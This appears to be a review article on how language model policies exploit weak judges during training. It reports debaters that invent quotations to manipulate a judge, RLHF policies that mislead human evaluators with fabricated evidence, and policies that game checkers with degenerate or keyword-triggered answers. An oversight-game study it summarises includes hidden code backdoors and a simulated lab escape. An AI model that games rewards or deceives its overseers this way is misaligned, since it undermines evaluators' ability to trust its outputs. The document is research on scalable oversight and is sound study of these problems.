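The judge can also slow the learning of a critic trained to help. In separate runs, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob according to the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it gave the verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

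### Making the judge weaker still

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the players wrote.

The policy exploited the weaker judge faster than the standard one. Adding Bob's critique helped, and adding a turn for Alice to answer it helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critique alone. The extra turn had not helped with the standard judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

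With both turns, the weakened judge started at a lower MCC than the standard judge did with only a critique, but its MCC declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping accuracy high, although a low starting level slows training.

The players often argued dishonestly. When Alice could not reply to Bob's critique, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. The solutions still improved, although both players were by then trying to manipulate the judge.

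### A critic that beat the judge

Another group ran a similar debate experiment at about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as the closest comparison to their own work. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the judge was weaker, and the problems came from MATH, an easier dataset. The policy's solutions became more accurate during training, but in this experiment the critic did learn to exploit the judge, winning with spurious criticisms.

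The critic condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not the solutions were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first turn and attack it in the second, when the other player could no longer reply.

Accuracy could still rise because most of the judge's new mistakes were false negatives. If the judge ends up accepting only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, training still favours correct solutions, but the signal is only 15% as strong as a perfect judge's. In the judge-only runs with Gemini, by contrast, the policy gained reward by getting wrong solutions accepted.

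The result is weaker evidence about difficult problems because, according to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The other group's main comparison also used only one random seed.

### People with limited time

In the experiments so far, a model was the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same training also makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch. (This is a separate paper from the account of Anthropic's automated researchers, whose first author is also a Wen.)

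In one task, a policy based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to assess each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

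The training reward came from reward models and simple tests, not from the evaluators. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's assessments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

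The accuracy of the answers barely improved in any of the three setups, but the evaluators approved more of them and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
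| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were not very reliable even before training, and in one setup they ended up wrong more often than right. To make the false-positive rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators were more likely to believe the policy's answers to these questions after training.

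Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort in the programming task, where they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the worse results.

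The study compares the policy only before and after training, so it can't show whether accuracy rose and then fell during training, as it did with the Gemini judge. Its evaluators were weak partly because they had limited time. Experts with a whole day might have caught many of the mistakes, though they could have checked far fewer answers.

In the reading task, the trained policy misled people by inventing more convincing evidence and arguing more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, its wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, checking programs this way would have led a developer to prefer the worse one. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set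 but all of the evaluator's tests.

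## What decides how fast and how far a judge is exploited?

The judge's blind spots seem to matter more than how much more capable the policy is. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them, but only if it produces wrong answers that trigger them often enough for training to reward those answers. The evidence about capability is the weakest, since it comes from small models and barely covers policies that are stronger than their judges.

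### The capability gap

A natural guess is that a policy fools its judge sooner the further ahead of it the policy is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of oversight around this gap. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. In one, the opponent hides a backdoor in a program and the guard inspects the code. In another, the guard judges a debate. They gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

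probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena. They assume that a player's rating in a game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

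Suppose both players are on the rising part, the guard has general ability g, and the opponent is ahead by Δ. Then

opponent's lead in the game = constant + (opponent's slope − guard's slope) × g + opponent's slope × Δ

The gap Δ therefore matters only if extra ability makes the opponent better at the game. In the debate game and in a simulated escape from a laboratory, extra ability hardly helped the opponent, and the guard's chances depended almost entirely on how capable the guard was. In the backdoor game, more capable opponents won more often, but mainly because their backdoors worked more often; the working ones were no harder to spot.

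Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 52% of the time in debate, where guessing gives 50%, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. But they only prompted the models to play these roles and did not train a policy against a judge. They suggest testing their model of oversight in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

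Two earlier experiments involved optimisation against a judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy exploited a weakened judge faster, while Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the same reward model sooner. Weakening the judge and enlarging the policy both widen the capability gap between them, but only weakening the judge makes the judge worse. The results therefore tentatively suggest that the judge's quality, rather than the gap, determines how fast it is exploited, although they come from very different experiments.

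### Changing both the policy and the judge

Wang varied both the judge and the policy in one study. Two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve GSM8K school maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Wang paired four judges with both policies, three with only the smaller one, and one with only the larger one, for a total of 12 pairs and 42 training runs.

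To compare judges with different habits, Wang first set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The *fooled fraction* then measures how much of the judge's remaining ability to reject wrong answers the policy has removed:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − starting false-positive rate) / (1 − starting false-positive rate)

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training, so the fooled fraction was (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. A value of 0 means the judge rejects wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them.

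Wang measured a judge's starting quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the six pairs whose policy and judge both came from the Qwen2.5 family. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Plateau | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
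|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 21 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |

The figure of 192 is an estimate because only one of the four runs reached the threshold. For both policies, a larger judge took longer to exploit and lost less of its ability to reject wrong answers.

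The second and last rows give the most informative comparison. The 0.5B policy took 26 steps to fool the 3B judge, while the 1.5B policy took 90, about 3.5 times as many, to fool the 7B judge. Yet the 3B judge was further ahead of its policy in size, at six times as large compared with about five times for the 7B judge. It was also further ahead on Wang's measure of skill, which compares the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy. If the gap between judge and policy decided the pace, fooling the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as fooling the 7B judge.

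That ratio depends partly on the threshold, because 0.5 is just above the level at which the 7B judge settled. With a threshold of 0.3, the 3B judge still crossed it 2.6 times sooner than the 7B judge. Wang had also chosen a second comparison in advance, between the first and fifth rows, and it showed a difference in the same direction.

Across all 12 pairs, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so policies tended to fool better judges less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, which could easily be chance. But 12 pairs are too few to show that the first correlation is stronger than the second. The AUC and the gap also overlap, because Wang calculates the gap from the AUC. Neither measure's correlation with speed was clearly different from zero.

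AUC also doesn't fully predict a judge's plateau. An OLMo judge and a Llama judge of similar size had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84, but their plateaus under the smaller policy were 0.85 and 0.67. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similarly loose relationship between accuracy and training results. In one study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

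The policy's size had no consistent effect. The larger policy took longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 under the 3B judge, but both policies reached it at about the same time under the 7B judge. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, but these results don't show that larger policies exploit fewer errors.

### Accuracy that never rose

Kenton and colleagues' policy improved before it began to lose accuracy, while Wang's policies mostly did not improve first. Judges accepted more and more of the answers, but no pair's accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, even at its peak. This figure is based on each model's most likely answer, averaged over the runs for each pair.

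During training, the policies' sampled answers became more accurate. Where Wang checked, this was mostly because the policies had become less random and usually sampled the answer that was already most likely. The same thing happened when correct answers earned the reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

The run with correct answers as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the training recipe could have worked for that policy with a better judge. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which might have been chance, so its flat accuracy may have had little to do with its judges.

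Only one of the eight judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it trained. It had 39% as many parameters as the policy but solved nearly as many of the test problems (58.5% against 61%), so it is a poor test of weak-to-strong training. The policy exploited it no sooner than it exploited the 1.5B judge. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left almost no room for a difference in how far the policy exploited them.

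Wang's results therefore count against a simple version of the gap account, in which increasing the judge's lead over the policy always gives more protection. They can't show what happens when the policy can do things that the judge can't follow. The gap might matter little until the policy overtakes the judge, and then matter a great deal.

### Why random mistakes mostly cost time

A judge's effect also depends on which mistakes it makes. In the simplest case, it makes them at random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that training against such a judge can still succeed, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

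Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at a problem and 20 are correct. The judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 14 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewards are wrong.

Training still makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, because it compares each answer with the average. The judge accepts 46% of all answers. A correct answer's chance of acceptance is 24 points above that average, and a wrong answer's is 6 points below it.

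The same calculation works for any numbers. Write a for the share of answers that are correct, t for the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and f for the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The average is a × t + (1 − a) × f, so

correct answer's advantage = t − average = (1 − a) × (t − f)

wrong answer's advantage = f − average = −a × (t − f)

The difference t − f is the factor J from earlier, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If J is positive, correct answers score above average, however rare they are. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers. If J is negative, training drives out the correct answers.

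In the simplified training described earlier, the log-odds of a correct answer rise at the rate J. With a perfect judge, the policy needs 3.6 units of training time to go from 20% correct to 90%. With the judge in the example, whose J is 0.3, it needs about 12. Both policies eventually approach 100%. Rad and colleagues analyse a more realistic algorithm, in which the speed also depends on how much the rewards vary, but the sign of J still determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

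Their result assumes that training continues for long enough and that nothing limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. A KL penalty does limit this. Under the best policy with this penalty, the odds of a correct answer are the starting odds times exp(J/β). With β at 0.2, the policy that starts at 20% correct ends at 97% under a perfect judge but only 53% under the judge with a J of 0.3, and training for longer doesn't close that gap.

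A limited training budget has a milder effect. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the policy in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments at a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under a clean checker. The theory predicts the direction well but doesn't capture everything that matters within a fixed number of steps.

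Some models also tolerate less noise than the theory allows. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths test when trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### How much random error a policy can tolerate

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* measured how much random errors harmed the training of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write short Python programs. A program's reward was mainly the share of its unit tests that it passed. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with some probability the researchers reversed every test result for the whole group. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up again.

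Late in training, the clean runs averaged 0.890 on new problems. Runs with reversal rates up to 20% came within 0.01 of that, and runs at 30% within about 0.02. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The intervals allow a loss of almost 0.03 at 20%, so these figures don't establish a safe level of noise.

Reversing a whole group makes program A less likely and program B more likely when the correct signal would have done the opposite. With a reversal rate of 20%, four updates in five go the right way, and the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. At a rate of 50%, the average signal is zero.

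Reversing results for individual programs is more disruptive than reversing whole groups, because it scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 with clean training. The average reward for each program was the same under both kinds of noise, so the difference suggests that J doesn't fully describe even random errors, although there were only two runs with individual errors.

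In the same paper's runs with language models as checkers, the smaller checker had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the policy. This is one of the few direct examples of a smaller model supervising a larger one. The policy began at 0.487 and improved to 0.704 within 39 steps, then declined to 0.652 while the checker's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, the policy reached 0.871 and stayed near that level.

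Each checker trained only one policy, and some of the improvement came from learning to finish answers in the required format. Still, the smaller checker did more than slow the policy's improvement. Its errors were mistakes the checker itself made, rather than noise redrawn at random.

### Why repeated mistakes are different

Repeated false positives, unlike random ones, favour particular kinds of wrong answer, and they can turn a useful judge into a misleading one partway through training.

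Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 79% are plainly wrong and 1% are wrong in a way that always fools the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and none of the plainly wrong ones. At the start, it accepts only about 1% of wrong answers, so J is 0.89. If the errors were random, the policy would quickly approach perfect accuracy. Because they repeat, the simplified training gives this instead:

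| Training time | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but accepted | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 89% | 4% | 7% | 65% | 0.25 |
| 6.6 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 100% | −0.10 |

J changes during training even though the judge does not, because training changes which wrong answers the policy gives. Once the plainly wrong answers are gone, the judge accepts every wrong answer that remains. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero. Rad and colleagues' rule still gives the right direction at every step, but only with the current value of J, not the value a developer measured before training.

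*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested repeatable errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. In one set of experiments, the checker accepted every answer that contained a chosen word. With a clean checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

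The difference comes from what else the policy does when it uses the word. After opening with "Certainly", the policy usually solved the problem normally, so rewarding the word didn't damage the arithmetic. The reward only removed the pressure to improve, since every answer now earned full marks. When the policy used the word "python", it tended to write code and then invent the output. Rewarding the word made this behavior more common, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic.

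The researchers measured each phrase's *conditional advantage*, which is how answers containing the phrase compared with the policy's other answers under the true checker. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually faded before the policy could exploit them.

Another experiment shows that a checker's error rate is a poor guide to how well training will go. A checker that also accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number caused a plateau. The researchers then removed half of these errors, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct number. The policy trained against this more accurate checker did worse. The remaining errors consistently pushed it in one direction.

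### Repeated mistakes that did little harm

Repeatable errors don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them every time. An expanded version has about 105 tests per problem and catches many of these programs.

The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model five times with the original tests and five times with the extra ones, on the same 250 problems. It fixed the main analysis before seeing the results, including how large a loss would count as important. After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.2 points more accurate on new problems. The data ruled out, at 95% confidence, a loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests.

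The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning. A detailed audit found that just under half of these programs were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests.

Policies apparently received rewards for wrong programs without learning to write more of them. They had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. On the problem where the original tests let through the most wrong programs, the audit found 55 definitely wrong ones, all different. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong one.

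The mistakes were also specific to particular problems. An incorrect program that passes the three tests for one problem is unlikely to pass the tests for another. A policy could earn rewards on thousands of problems by exploiting a language model judge's bias toward confident, complete-looking working. This may be why policies exploit judges so much more readily than they exploited these tests.

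The result held up reasonably well in two other small model families, but it covers only short training runs. A larger policy might find a pattern that works across problems. In an exploratory analysis, policies trained on the original tests also improved less on new problems with weak tests. The 1.6-point difference depended heavily on a few problems and did not clearly appear in the other families.

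### An error has to come up before it can earn a reward

A judge can have a serious weakness that does no harm because the policy never finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. For each kind of wrong answer, they calculated its *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy gives this answer × how often the judge accepts it

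The exposure of a kind of wrong answer is the number of answers of that kind we expect the judge to reward per step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One kind of wrong answer makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A second kind makes up only 0.5% of responses, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

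Lyu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with seven judges that checked its maths answers against the correct ones. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate response that some judges accept even though they make no real attempt at the problem. The policy almost never gave these responses on its own (19 of 174,760 samples), and none of the three runs that started from an unaltered policy led to exploitation within 300 steps.

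The researchers therefore taught the policy to give these responses occasionally by mixing them into its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. They varied the amounts so that the policy's most frequent responses were not always the ones the judges accepted most readily.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first response it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that response from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and predicting it from the policy's starting habits alone would have been correct in 2.

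Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four, they blocked one kind of response to imitate a developer fixing a known weakness, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited response in three of the four. In the other six, they planted only two kinds of response, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Exposure correctly predicted which of the two would be exploited every time, and exploitation began within the period they had forecast.

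Exposure also helps predict when exploitation begins. In the main runs, no response with a starting exposure below about 1.9 became a problem within 300 steps. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until a response became a problem. Policies had usually been rewarded for a response a few hundred times before that happened.

A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared an original model with a version fine-tuned to check answers, using each as a judge. The fine-tuned judge was right more often, 97.9% of the time against 93.3%, but it was much more likely to accept some of the degenerate responses. On difficult problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

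### When honest answers rarely earn a reward

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy could rarely solve. Easier problems had none, even for some responses with high exposure. This follows from how training compares answers in a group.

In Lyu and colleagues' version of training, an answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, a degenerate response may be the only one the judge accepts, so training pushes strongly toward it. The push is weaker on an easy problem because the judge also accepts several correct answers.

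More capable policies may be slower to exploit some weaknesses because they can earn more reward by answering correctly. But they can also produce a wider range of persuasive wrong answers. Neither effect depends directly on the capability gap between the policy and its judge, which may partly explain why researchers have found no consistent effect of policy size.

Exposure is better at predicting which wrong answer spreads first than which one eventually dominates. Once one kind of wrong answer fills most of a group, the average reward is close to that answer's acceptance rate, and only something that the judge accepts more often can gain. In the earlier example, the response that the judge accepts 60% of the time would spread first, but the one that it accepts 90% of the time could later replace it. Lyu and colleagues planted such pairs of responses, and in four runs the more readily accepted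 one started with lower exposure. It later replaced the other response in three of those runs, and in the fourth it disappeared from the policy's output before it could take over.

Chance also matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, ten runs on the same maths problems differed only in their random starting conditions. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Lyu and colleagues' audit needs a list of suspicious responses and a way to recognise them, which is feasible for responses that make no attempt at the problem. The audit in the leaky-test study instead needed a better set of tests. It sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted fairly accurately which problems would produce unearned rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

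Both audits rely on something more trustworthy than the judge to identify wrong answers, and both sample only the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each set of problems, which would probably miss a response that the policy gives once in 100,000 attempts. A long training run could still produce that response. A fluent solution with a wrong sum also would not stand out on any list of suspicious responses.

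## Is the dividing line really supervised learning against reinforcement learning?

No, a better predictor is whether the student can raise its score by finding outputs that the supervisor didn't supply. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to copy its supervisor's mistakes, and training on a fixed set of preferences can push a model past the point where its outputs improve. Several recent methods mix features of supervised and reinforcement learning, so they are good tests of this predictor.

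### Reinforcement learning that rewards copying

Suppose a weak teacher solves each maths problem once and developers record its final answer. They then train a stronger policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 when it doesn't. The policy learns from its own fresh attempts, but it gets the highest reward by always giving the teacher's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A policy that does this has a PGR of 0, just like a student that fits weak labels perfectly.

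If the teacher's answer to the picture problem was 31, a solution is rewarded only if it ends in 31, however fluent its working, so no other wrong answer is rewarded. The damage therefore stays limited however long training lasts, as it does with weak labels.

In practice, the policy may never learn many of those errors. Suppose it gives the right answer to some problem 70% of the time and the teacher's wrong answer only 1% of the time. With a β of 0.2, the formula for the best policy raises the probability of the teacher's answer to 60%. But 92% of batches of eight attempts would not include that answer, and the policy learns nothing from those batches because every attempt earns the same reward.

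Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, relied on something similar. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems, identified the ones it kept failing, and had another model write new problems about the same concepts. In one experiment, a teacher they describe as generally weaker supplied the answers. Before training on a problem, they sampled several solutions from the policy and kept the problem only if a moderate share, such as 25% to 75%, matched the teacher's answer. They argue that this removes wrong labels because the policy rarely makes the same mistake as the teacher.

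The argument works better for some mistakes than others. Suppose the filter draws eight samples from the policy and keeps a problem only if between two and six of them match the teacher's answer. If the policy gives the teacher's wrong answer 3% of the time, the problem has about a 2% chance of passing. If it gives that answer 40% of the time, the chance is 89%. The filter therefore removes mistakes that the policy rarely makes and keeps those that the policy already shares with the teacher. It also discards correct answers to problems that the policy almost never solves, where a teacher could help most.

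The student improved on all nine measures that Liang and colleagues report for this experiment and finished ahead of the teacher on eight. However, the student had started out stronger than the teacher on only two of them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the teacher scored 7.2% and the student rose from 13.8% to 17.5%. On geometry problems, the teacher scored 63.0% and the student rose from 66.8% to 67.5%. On the other seven, the student was learning from a better model, so most of the improvement isn't evidence of weak-to-strong learning. The main results also give only accuracies, which don't show how many of the teacher's errors the student picked up.

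### Overoptimisation without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without building a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy π is the best one for some reward, then, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, that reward must be

implied score of y = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

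where π₀ is the starting policy. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry rule and adjusts the policy until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. This is classification on a fixed dataset. The model writes no responses during training, and no judge scores any.

The results can still get worse in the same way as under reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

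Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the penalty for moving was weak, the best results came after only a quarter of the data. As in Burns and colleagues' preference task, the models had not yet seen any example twice, so memorisation doesn't explain the fall. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these results well, although a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit them about as well.

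DPO allows this because it only constrains the two responses in each pair relative to each other. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two responses a 10% probability, and training lowers the preferred one to 8% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With a β of 0.5, the predicted chance that the preferred response wins rises from 50% to 80%, so the fit improves. But 11.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared, and some of those may be bad.

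For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices had little or no relationship with its win rate. Model size did affect overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no sign of it. The smaller models' implied scores also depended more on length, a feature that is easy to learn and exaggerate.

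This is good evidence of overoptimisation but weaker evidence of error exploitation. The falling win rates show that the summaries got worse by GPT-4's standard, but they don't show that the people who supplied the preferences would have approved of the worse ones. Rafailov and colleagues think the causes may differ from those in reinforcement learning. The people supplying preferences were also not weak supervisors of these small models in the usual sense.

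### Imitating a weak model's reasoning

Most weak-to-strong experiments train the student on short labels. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* instead fine-tunes it on the weak teacher's complete solutions to maths problems, including the reasoning. The teachers had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but the student's training is ordinary supervised learning. The student generates no text during training and is trained only to make the teacher's text more probable.

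The student in the table is a 7-billion-parameter maths model that scored 60.2% on the MATH test before training. It reached 80.2% after reinforcement learning with correct answers, and that score is the ceiling.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, trained on all solutions | Student, correct solutions only | Student, wrong solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | not reported |
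| 1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 70.2% |

Imitating the smaller teacher lowered the student's score by 8 points. Its PGR was still 0.41 because the teacher had scored only 32.2%. Training only on the teacher's correct solutions instead raised the student's score by 9 points, but this filter needs the correct answers, so the supervision isn't purely weak.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer raised the student's score by 10 points. A long solution can contain many sound steps and one bad one, and fine-tuning gives every word roughly equal weight. The student seems mainly to have learned to reason at length. In one example, its solution grew from 307 tokens to 984, and it kept the structure of the teacher's solution while correcting the arithmetic. A 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not learned to reason this way raised the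 student only to 67.2%, less than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher did.

Apart from this example, the main results don't measure copied errors. The 8-point loss could come from repeating the small teacher's particular mistakes or from adopting a generally worse way of working. The student can't exploit a judge's errors because no judge scores its solutions.

### Learning from a weak agent's failures

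Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, gave a strong model records of attempts at multi-step tasks by a weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The tasks were shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop), running simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and doing household chores in a text-based world (AlfWorld). Each environment scored the completed attempts.

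Ye and colleagues merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree, whose branches show where a successful attempt diverged from a failed one. They used a form of DPO to train the strong model, Llama 2 13B, to prefer the better branch at each split. Separately, they searched the tree for a high-scoring path and fine-tuned the strong model to imitate it. They also used DPO to train the ceiling model to prefer expert demonstrations over its own attempts.

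| Environment (average reward) | Weak agent | Preference training | Imitating selected paths | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.1 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.2 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| AlfWorld | 44.8 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |

Imitating selected paths recovered nearly 90% of the gap on WebShop and AlfWorld and slightly over 100% on ScienceWorld. However, these figures provide little evidence about weak judgement, because the weak agent only supplied the attempts and the environment determined which were good.

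The preference training penalised the student for differing from the weak agent, and β set the strength of that penalty. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the ScienceWorld reward from 54.9 to 49.2, below the 53.6 that the strong model had reached by imitating expert demonstrations. The drop looks like a result of copying the weak agent, but Ye and colleagues measured rewards and success rates rather than copied or exploited errors.

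### Asking the weak model for advice

A weak model that can't solve a problem may still detect that an answer ignored one of the conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance. They then train the strong model so that its word probabilities without the critique match those it produces with the critique. In each round of training, the strong model writes new answers and the weak model criticises them.

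The student writes and refreshes the outputs, but training doesn't reward it for the critic's approval. Debate training, by contrast, rewards both players for persuading the judge. A misleading critique can still do harm if it gets through the filter, because the student learns to behave as if it had received that advice.

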